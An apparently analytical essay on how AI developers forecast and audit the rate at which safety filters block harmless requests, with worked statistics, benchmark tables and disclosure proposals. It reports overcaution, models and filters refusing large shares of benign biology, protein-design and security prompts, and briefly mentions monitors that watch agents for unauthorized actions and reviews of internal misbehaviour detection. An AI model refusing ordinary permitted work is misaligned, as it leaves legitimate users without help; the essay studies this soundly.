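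Few researchers have published a filter's error rates both on a test set and in real use. Cunningham and colleagues, who come closest, set two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and both refused a smaller share of Anthropic's production traffic. Their two-stage system refused 0.036%, but that figure isn't a fair comparison because they had set its second stage to refuse 0.1% when working alone, and in use only about a tenth of traffic reached that stage.

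These are flag rates, so they don't show whether the share of harmless requests refused also fell. WildChat may contain a larger share of suspicious requests than Claude's traffic does. The results also come from one company's filters on a narrow subject.

Test results also depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts selected to provoke refusals. Ordinary users rarely write such prompts, so a forecast based on them would probably be far too high.

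A test set can also be too easy. *ORFuzz* (2025), a study of mistaken refusals, found that three of the five models it examined refused none of the harmless prompts in XSTest, another common test set. A developer who relied on XSTest would have reported a mistaken-refusal rate of zero for those three models, although the study found mistaken refusals to be widespread. People surveyed for the study also often disagreed with the test sets about which prompts were harmless.

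Tests built from attacks are no better for forecasting how many legitimate users a filter will affect. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) measured a filter's precision at 73% and its recall at 69% on examples written to fool it. The paper warns against applying these figures to production traffic and notes that nobody has yet tested the filter on a representative sample.

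### Traffic changes after release

A filter's overall flag rate is an average over different kinds of use. If each kind i makes up a share wᵢ of traffic, and the filter flags a share rᵢ of it, then

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Suppose a filter flags 6% of coding requests and 0.5% of everything else. If coding makes up 20% of traffic, the overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1.6%. If coding grows to 60% of traffic, the overall rate rises to 3.8%, even though the filter has not changed. The increase of 2.2 percentage points equals the 40-point rise in coding's share multiplied by the 5.5-point difference between the two flag rates.

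The rates differ this much in practice. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, for several filters on five collections of prompts. One filter scored 0.97 on one collection and 0.58 on another.

Fable 5 at launch is the best example, because its filters treated biology differently from other subjects. If they triggered in 95% of biology sessions and 2% of the rest, a rise in biology from 1% to 5% of sessions would have raised the overall rate from 2.9% to 6.7%, well above the forecast.

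The launch plan was likely to change who used the model. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions at no extra cost until 22 June, then charge subscribers separately for using it. The company called demand "difficult to predict". The suspension on 12 June came before that change, but Anthropic made a similar offer in July, with one week of included use before separate charges began. People who pay for each task may save the model for difficult work and ask their everyday questions elsewhere.

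A better model can also attract longer tasks. Anthropic advertised that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. Longer sessions are more likely to be flagged at least once, so a forecast of the share of sessions flagged would be too low if it were based on how people used an older, weaker model, even if they kept asking about the same subjects.

Changes in traffic can also lower the flag rate without any improvement in the filters. The security companies that use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, would otherwise have been among the users flagged most often on Fable 5, so each one that moves to Mythos 5 lowers Fable 5's average.

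### Choosing the version that looks best

Developers usually test many versions of a classifier and keep one that does well. Some of its success is luck, which doesn't carry over to new conversations. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a safety measure that all have a true false positive rate of 0.5%, and tests each on its own sample of 5,000 harmless conversations. Each version should flag about 25 conversations, with a standard error of about 5. On average, the lowest count among the 20 will be about 16, or 0.32%. If the developer releases the version with that count and publishes its test result as the forecast, the real rate will be more than one and a half times the forecast.

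A limit on false positives has a similar effect. If the developer accepts only versions that flag at most 20 of the 5,000 conversations, or 0.4%, each version has about a 19% chance of passing by luck. Three or four of the 20 versions would probably pass, even though the true false positive rate of every version is above the limit.

Luck matters less with larger samples. If the developer tested each version on 200,000 conversations, the luckiest version would show about 0.47%. Testing the chosen version again on new conversations would remove the bias, as long as the developer didn't use the new result to choose a different version.

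Cunningham and colleagues made such a choice when they combined the scores of two classifiers. They picked the weighting that let the fewest attacks through on the test set, then reported the combination's success on that same set. This could make the filter look better at stopping attacks, but it doesn't directly affect the refusal rate, which they held at 0.1% of WildChat. The effect was probably small, because equal weights worked almost as well for their best combination. They also warn that relying only on artificial tests can lead to "overfitting on limited test cases".

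The 0.38-point figure from Sharma and colleagues may not have this bias. They chose their thresholds using WildChat and OR-Bench, then measured refusals on conversations from Claude.ai. Using separate data prevents the bias only if they did not adjust the classifiers again after seeing the result, which is unclear from the paper.

### Averages that hide the affected group

A forecast can be correct for users overall but far too low for the people who most need to know it, as the 5% forecast was for biologists when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

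A filter's false positive rate can vary widely even within one profession. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested the Bedrock Guardrail, a commercial filter, on examples from law. In one legal test set, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 23.3% across 12 risk categories and averaged 11.3%. In another, it was 20% in one category, 13.3% in a second and zero in the other four, for an average of 5.5%. A law firm would need to know which categories its own work falls into to make use of either average.

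When a few users receive most of the flags, they also make almost all the complaints, so a developer can forecast accurately and still be told the forecast was wrong.

### Correct flags and uncounted refusals

To estimate from a flag rate how many harmless requests will be affected, the developer has to decide how many flags were correct. Developers may overestimate that number, particularly when the classifier did well in testing, and the forecast will then be too low.

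*StepShield* (2026), a test of monitors that watch AI agents for unauthorized actions, shows why this can go wrong. Its best monitor caught 95.4% of the harmful cases and mistakenly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. In the test, 8.1% of cases were harmful, and about 60% of the monitor's alerts were correct. The share of correct alerts falls quickly when harm is rarer:

| Harmful share of cases | Correct share of alerts |
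|---|---|
| 8.1% | 60% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% |

In the last row, the monitor would flag about 5,690 of 100,000 cases, and about 5,590 of those would be harmless. A developer who assumed that half the alerts were correct would estimate that 2,845 flagged cases were harmless, about half the true figure.

Reviewing a sample of flags is much better than guessing, but reviewers can make the same kind of mistake as the classifier. Anthropic counts taking malware apart to see how it works and investigating attacks on one's own network as benign uses. But a reviewer who finds malicious code in a flagged session could easily mark the flag as correct. A second classifier trained on the same rules may also repeat the first one's errors.

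The developer's definition of a correct flag can also lower the forecast, for instance if the forecast leaves out the low-risk security work that Anthropic knowingly blocks.

A forecast of the classifier's blocks also leaves out refusals by the model itself. In the study of OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts, and Opus 5 itself refused another 6.2%. Counting only the classifier's blocks would therefore have missed about a quarter of the refusals.

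Those written refusals are easy to miscount, and the same counting method can make one model's refusal rate too low and another's too high. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* compared a program that looks for phrases that typically open a refusal with a judgement of the whole answer. For Opus 5, the program counted refusals on 7.0% of prompts, compared with 11.5% when the whole answer was judged, because the model often declined in a conversational tone that the program missed. For GPT-5 mini, which often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, the program counted 32.8%, compared with 20.9%.

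### Users who reword requests or leave

Forecasts based on stored conversations or shadow mode do not include what people do after a block. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5 users turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. If they do, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message and try again. Each new attempt can trigger another flag.

Suppose a filter flags 50 of 100,000 requests in shadow mode. Once the filter is active, each affected user rewords the request until it goes through, and each new wording has a 60% chance of being flagged. Each originally flagged request would then produce an expected 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 flags. The total would be about 125 flags, and the flag rate would be about 2.5 times the forecast, but the number of affected people would not change.

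The option to turn off switching also affects what counts as a fallback. With switching off, a flagged conversation pauses, and if the user then gives up, no other model has answered. The launch forecast covered sessions with "no fallback at all", and Anthropic has not explained whether that includes paused sessions. If it does, the fallback rate could fall simply because more users turned switching off.

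When people leave or learn to avoid certain subjects, later counts fall, so a forecast that was too low at launch can appear correct a few months later. Someone who spends ten minutes rewording a harmless question before sending it may never trigger a flag, even though the filter has taken up their time.

*RAW* (2026) proposes a way to estimate from real chat records how refusals affect whether users continue. Without such estimates, developers can only guess how users will react to a new filter. The paper identifies soft or partial refusals, where an answer leaves out part of what the user wanted, as one source of error. Ordinary counts of flags also miss these refusals.

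### Filters that change after the forecast

A forecast applies only to a filter at a particular setting. Anthropic's 5% figure applied to the filters of 9 June, and by 1 July the company had added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless coding requests. If the launch rate was 4% and cybersecurity accounted for half of it, an increase of just over 50% in cybersecurity fallbacks would have pushed the average above 5%.

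The 0.03% for the hidden limit on AI development went out of date even sooner, when Anthropic replaced the limit with a visible filter.

Developers may also tighten filters faster than they loosen them. Anthropic released its new cybersecurity classifier 19 days after the government acted on the Amazon report, but took about two months after launch to narrow the biology filter. Two examples do not establish a pattern, but one is plausible because a way around a filter can lead to government action or a serious attack within days, while most mistaken flags only annoy people.

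Anthropic has promised that as soon as it confirms that a way around its safeguards is among the most severe, it will start deploying preliminary measures. A filter built that quickly will probably block more harmless work than one refined over weeks. A forecast made at launch could not include this effect, because the filter did not exist yet.

### The interest in a small number

A small forecast helps a developer sell its product. According to Goldman, Anthropic launched Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. At that moment, a statement that a quarter of biologists' sessions would switch to a weaker model would have been less welcome than a statement that 5% of all sessions would. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic's estimate or that any of the other developers changed a figure for commercial reasons.

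A developer can make the effect on legitimate users look smaller without publishing a false number. It can measure the effect per request, per session and per user, then publish only the smallest percentage. It can publish the average rate but not the rate for the most affected group. It can also stop analysing the data once the result is low enough to announce.

Anthropic's choice of follow-up figures fits this concern. It gave percentages for the reductions in August and September, but not for the increase in July. The omission may be innocent, since Anthropic had little time to measure the July classifier before releasing it. But a reader who added up only the published changes would think the filters had become steadily less intrusive.

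### Why a forecast may be too high

Complaints make mistakes look more common than they are, because people whose requests go through have nothing to report. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, mentions dozens of false positives reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. Suppose there were 50 such reports among a million users. If half of the affected users complained, the filter affected 100 people, or 0.01%. If only one in 200 complained, it affected 10,000, or 1%. OpenAI's phrase "a very small portion" would easily fit the first figure and might also fit the second.

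Striking examples are easy to remember, but the problems they show may last only a day. Understanding AI reports that its reporter asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on 10 June and Fable 5 switched to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. Anthropic may have changed the filter, or the classifier may have given inconsistent results. Many readers would have seen the example without learning how briefly the problem lasted.

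Developers also have reasons to forecast too high. Being wrong in public is embarrassing, and a cautious ceiling such as "less than 5%" remains true if the real rate is 1%, though it gives users little idea of how likely they are to be affected. Apple deliberately assumed a false match rate far above the one it had measured. Discord's "over 90%" would still be correct if it asked only 2% of its users for proof of age.

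Finally, developers often launch with strict filters and relax them later. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable 5's safeguards at launch "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company would tune them over time. Someone who first used Fable 5 in the autumn may well have had fewer fallbacks than a forecast for June would suggest.

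These effects can partly cancel each other. The next example starts with the luckiest of 20 versions, adds the shift towards coding, and then tightens and loosens the filter. The sizes of the changes are invented, except for the 60% reduction, which Anthropic claimed for its cybersecurity false positives.

| Stage | Change | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | – | 0.32% |
| New conversations replace the test sample | Multiplied by 1.6 | 0.5% |
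| Coding grows from 20% to 60% of traffic | Multiplied by 2.4 | 1.2% |
| The developer tightens the filter | Multiplied by 1.5 | 1.8% |
| The developer loosens the filter | Reduced by 60% | 0.7% |

The rate peaks at more than five times the forecast. An outsider who measured it only after the last change would find a rate about twice the forecast and could not tell that the filter had ever flagged 1.8%.

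## What a developer would have to publish for outsiders to check

Outsiders can test a released filter without the developer's help by sending it harmless prompts and counting how many it blocks. From the results, they can learn which kinds of legitimate work the filter interrupts and whether a new version interrupts less of it. To work out how many users the filter affects, they would also need to know what users send, and only the developer knows that.

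### Public sets of harmless prompts

The first collection of this kind, *XSTest* (2023), has 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. It traced many mistaken refusals to models overreacting to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) automatically generated many more such prompts. It counts a refusal as mistaken if a safe and plausible answer was possible, for instance when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

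Newer collections focus on the subjects that filters target. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 144 benign biology prompts written by specialists, some about the well-known basics of risky topics. Most models answered over 98% of the prompts. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on protein design. Its 47 benign prompts all concern human proteins, and one is a request to design a molecule that binds to a common target of cancer drugs. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or less of the benign prompts.

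The table compares five of the models that appear in both studies. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, refused far more often in RefusalBench:

| Model | Benign prompts refused in BioTIER | Benign prompts refused in RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | about 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | about 2% or less | 91.5% |
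| Grok 4.20 | 2% to 5% | 3.0% |

The BioTIER results suggest that GPT-5.5 hardly ever refuses harmless biology questions, but a protein designer would see it refuse often. BioTIER and RefusalBench counted refusals differently, but their choice of prompts probably explains much of the gap. Even within RefusalBench, Anthropic's four models together refused 10% of the benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of those to design an enzyme.

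Refusal rates also vary widely in tests of longer tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, and the 16 combinations of model and software refused between 7% and 74% of them. Most refusals came from the developers' filters, not the models. According to the paper, its routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", so some of these refusals may have been justified.

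For cybersecurity, *PurpCode* (2025) used two collections of harmless requests. CyberSecEval FRR has 750 requests for code that could be mistaken for an attack, and XSCode has 589 short programming requests. The XSCode score counts both refusals and insecure code as failures, so it isn't a refusal rate.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts that students wrote while defending computer systems against professional attackers in a team competition. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, including 43.8% of those about making systems more secure and none of those about reading logs. They refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. The models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but anyone with access to the prompts could run them again on current filters.

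### Why these tests don't give the share of users affected

An outsider would need to know how common prompts like those in a test set are in real use to turn the test's error rate into a share of sessions. Opus 4.7's refusals of prompts like RefusalBench's benign ones would affect about 0.008% of all sessions if one session in 10,000 resembled those prompts, and about 0.8% if one in 100 did.

Difficult test cases can make a filter look worse than it is on typical traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting impersonation, therefore recommends using the actual service's harmless traffic to calculate what share of alerts are correct.

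Test sets are better suited to checking a developer's claims of improvement. Suppose a filter blocks 40 of 100 harmless biology prompts before an update, and the developer claims the update cut such blocks by 85%. If the claim holds for these prompts, the filter should now block about 6 of them, a drop far too large to be chance. But someone has to have run the test before the update, when nobody outside the company knew it was coming. Marshall and colleagues have set up a public tracker that could provide those earlier results.

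Regular testing can also reveal changes for the worse. Weidener and colleagues found that refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every prompt in the most dangerous group, so the increase came with no improvement there. But a public test loses some of its value over time, because a developer can adjust its filter until the published prompts get through.

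### Fallback counts from independent benchmarks

Companies and researchers who run benchmarks have started to report how often filters interfere with their tests. For Fable 5 in June, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) listed the four benchmarks that refusals affected most, but gave no counts. For Fable 5.1 in September, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave counts for two benchmarks. Others who run benchmarks have also published figures for Fable 5.1, but in different units.

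| Source | Test | What was counted | Blocked or answered by a fallback model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Intelligence Index | Output tokens | About 4% |
| Vals AI | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks | 8.6% |
| Vals AI | SRE Bench | Tasks | 74.4% |
| LatchBio | SpatialBench-Verified, through Claude Code | Attempts | 16.8% |
| LatchBio | SpatialBench-Verified, through Pi | Attempts | 49.3% |
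| *EnigmaForge* | Questions hidden in stories | Attempts | 97.5% |

The LatchBio rows, from *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong*, show that the same model can refuse three times as often on the same benchmark when it runs in different software. With Claude Opus 5, the difference went the other way on most of LatchBio's benchmarks. A developer's average for a model could therefore be badly wrong for customers who use it through another company's tool.

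LatchBio found that most refusals outside its biosecurity tests came after Fable 5.1 had started work, typically after four commands. A test that checked only whether the filter accepted the opening request would have missed these refusals.

The last row comes from *EnigmaForge* (2026). The filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, compared with 206 for Fable 5 and none for GPT-6 Astra. That same month, Anthropic had announced 60% fewer false positives from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. That may still be true for ordinary cybersecurity work, but the benchmark shows that some users could have had more legitimate requests blocked.

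Independent testing also depends on the developer's terms. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

### A minimum disclosure

A developer could give outsiders most of what they need in a short table. The example is invented.

| Item | What the developer might write |
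|---|---|
| Unit | Sessions with at least one flag, as a share of all sessions. Users with at least one flag in the month, as a share of all users |
| Population and dates | All chat and coding sessions from 1 to 31 October. Customers whose data we don't keep are included in the count of flags but not in the review |
| Classifier version | Biology classifier 5 and cybersecurity classifier 3, with the same thresholds all month |
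| How harmlessness was judged | Two specialists independently read each of 400 randomly drawn flagged sessions and sorted them into published categories |
| Result and interval | 2% of sessions flagged. 85% of the flags were harmless, with a 95% interval of 81.5% to 88.5% |
| Breakdown | The same figures for each product and for software, security, biology, medicine and education |
| Follow-up | We will publish the November figures in the same units by 15 January |

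Before release, the developer would fill in the same table with its forecast and describe the test behind it. The forecast needs a follow-up date so that outsiders can tell when the follow-up is overdue. Both have to use the same unit, because a change from tasks to tokens could look like an improvement.

The classifier version matters because developers can change a filter without renaming the model. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* compares Fable 5's benchmark scores before its suspension and after its return with stricter cybersecurity filters. The model's score for diagnosing faults from a running system's records fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score on a separate test of office-style work barely changed. A single figure for "Fable 5" would have hidden this change, although benchmark scores don't measure how many requests the filters flagged.

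The developer also needs to name the formula used for the interval. *BACGUARD* (2026), a paper on protecting web applications, reports no blocks in 1,732 harmless requests and concludes that the false positive rate is at most 0.22%. The Wilson interval, which Weidener and colleagues use because it works well near zero, gives the same figure, while the 3/n rule would give 0.17%. The difference is small, but a developer who didn't have to name the formula could choose whichever gave the better number.

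An interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for differences between test traffic and real traffic. BACGUARD's 1,732 requests came from a program that imitates users. Testing with a real browser instead revealed parts of the applications that the handwritten requests had missed.

Readers also need to know who decided which test examples were harmless. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* acknowledges as a weakness that its tests used a small handwritten set that no second person had checked.

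The breakdown by profession is the hardest item, because developers often don't know what their users do for a living. They could ask a sample of users, or group sessions by subject instead. Grouping by subject is less precise, because it would put a teacher's toxicology question with a toxicologist's, but it is still much more useful than an average over all users.

### A worked audit

Suppose a developer reports that its filters flagged 2% of sessions last month. Auditors draw 400 of the flagged sessions at random, read them and judge 340 to be harmless. That is 85% of the flags. The standard error is

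√(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 1.8 percentage points,

so the 95% interval is 85% plus or minus 3.5 points. Harmless sessions that the filters flagged make up 0.85 × 2% = 1.7% of all sessions, with an interval of about 1.63% to 1.77%.

The auditors draw from the flagged sessions because a random sample of 400 from all sessions would contain only about 8 flags. They can leave the other 98% unread and still get a good estimate of the false positive rate. The rate would be 1.71% (1.7 / 99.7) if all the unflagged sessions were harmless, and 1.80% if harmful sessions that the filters missed made up as much as 5% of all sessions.

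Reviewers' mistakes matter more than sampling error. Suppose reviewers misjudge one in ten sessions of either kind. If the true harmless share is x, they would on average call 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) of the sessions harmless. If that figure is 85%, x is about 94%, well outside the sampling interval. Having two people judge each session independently would show how often they disagree, although both could still make the same mistake.

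The developer may be unable to read some flagged sessions because it has agreed not to keep the customer's data. If these account for 20% of flags, the 85% harmless share applies only to the other 80%. The harmless share of all flags would then lie between 68% and 88%, depending on whether none or all of the unreadable flags were harmless. The developer should publish that range instead of assuming that the unreadable flags are like the readable ones.

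To carry out the audit, the auditors would need:

- the total number of sessions, and a complete list of the flagged ones with the date, product and classifier version
- the right to choose the 400 sessions themselves
- everything the classifier read in those sessions, including attached files, search results and the names of connected tools
- an anonymous code for each user, so that they can count people as well as sessions

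Outsiders would also have to check that the list is complete. They could open ordinary accounts, trigger the filter 300 times and look for those sessions on the list. If all 300 were there, the 3/n rule would put the share of missing flags below about 1%, provided the developer couldn't recognize the auditors' accounts.

To estimate how many people were affected, the auditors should sample users instead of sessions. If 20,000 flagged sessions came from 4,000 users, the auditors could sample 400 of those users and count how many had at least one harmless session flagged. If 300 did, about 3,000 people were affected. The audit would still miss people who left before the month began. It would also miss refusals by the model itself, unless the developer records them as flags.

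### Objections to disclosure

Reading flagged sessions raises a serious privacy objection because some contain questions about symptoms or lab results. Removing names helps, but a description of a rare illness can still identify someone. Asking users for permission would protect them better but make the sample less representative, since some users, such as security researchers with confidential clients, would be more likely than others to refuse.

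The privacy objection is much weaker against publishing totals, because the developer doesn't have to publish any conversations. Totals for small groups could still identify people. If a developer reported three flagged users in one university's toxicology department, their colleagues might guess who they were. The developer could combine small groups into larger ones to reduce this risk.

Developers may also worry that publishing this information would help attackers. A list of flagged and unflagged prompts could show an attacker what the filter catches and what it misses, but a statement that 85% of flagged requests are harmless would not help anyone reword a request to get past it. A detailed breakdown carries somewhat more risk because it might suggest which kinds of work are best to imitate, though attackers can already learn this by trying different requests on any filter whose decisions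 they can see.

A developer could publish a hash of its list of flagged sessions before the auditors draw their sample. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one letter of the text produces a different code. If the developer later removed embarrassing sessions, the list would no longer match the published hash. Weidener and colleagues used hashes for 15 prompts that every model should refuse. They withheld the prompts but published the selection rules, each model's results and a hash of each prompt, so approved researchers who later receive the prompts can confirm that nobody has altered them.

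Commercial secrecy is a reasonable ground for withholding some details. Competitors could judge how well each product is doing from its number of sessions, but not from percentages and sample sizes. A company can also keep its filter secret and still let others examine the method. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a paper by Uber researchers, withholds the instructions for their production filter on security and proprietary grounds, but releases the test set and enough detail for others to build a similar filter.

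If only one developer publishes its error rate, it may look worse than its competitors. This is a reason to require the same figures from all developers, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for online platforms. The definitions should be clearer than those in the Act's templates.

The review would be a modest amount of work for a large AI company. If two specialists each spent 15 minutes on a session, 400 sessions would take 200 hours. Separate samples of 400 for five products would take 1,000 hours, about half a year's work for one person. A smaller sample would take less time but make the results for each group of users less precise. With only 20 sessions from biologists, for example, the margin of error on an 85% result would be about 16 percentage points.

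### Full publication, totals or an outside auditor

These objections apply very differently to the three main forms of disclosure.

| | Full publication of flagged sessions | Totals only | Totals confirmed by an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check whether flags were harmless | Anyone | Only the developer | The auditor |
| Risk to users' privacy | High | Low if groups are large | Moderate, since a few outsiders read some sessions |
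| Help to attackers | Considerable | Little | Little |
| Main weakness | Many users could not safely be included | Readers have to trust the developer's judgement | Readers have to trust the auditor's independence |

Publishing every session in full would expose users and help attackers, but leaving out the sensitive ones would remove many of the most important cases. Totals alone would be much better than an undefined percentage, and outsiders could use them to test a forecast of the flag rate, but not to establish how many flags were mistakes. Similarly, with Apple's photo-scanning plan, outsiders could redo the calculation but not the test behind it.

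The best arrangement is therefore probably to publish the totals and let an auditor confirm them under a confidentiality agreement. AI companies have already accepted comparable inspections for other purposes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside AI companies might act against those companies' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, access to internal models and a wide range of unpublished information.

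METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary on an aggregator site, the companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. An audit of false positives could use the same terms if, before the audit starts, both sides also agree to publish the error rate. Otherwise, developers could withhold the rate after seeing it, and only flattering rates might be published.

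### Embedded evaluators and frontier AI laws

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. They would be well placed to do this kind of audit, but no published terms were found that cover examining effects on legitimate users.

Recent outside reviews have focused on misbehaviour by AI rather than on how safety measures affect legitimate users. In October, METR published a review of the section on misaligned AI in Anthropic's August risk report. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaviour by its own AI. With similar access, two people could read the 400 sessions in the example in three weeks.

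The main frontier AI rules also focus on severe harm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers large-scale risks. A developer could follow such rules by showing that its filters stop dangerous requests, without counting the harmless ones they block. We found no evidence that any of these rules, or Illinois' SB 315, requires such a count, though only a clause-by-clause reading could rule out such a requirement.

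Voluntary standards might be easier to extend than laws. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions two that its staff contributed to. STREAM lists what companies should disclose to show that their safety evaluations are rigorous, and at that time it focused on chemical and biological weapons. AEF-1 covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. A company that already reports under STREAM how well its biology filter stops misuse could also report the share of harmless biology sessions the filter blocks.
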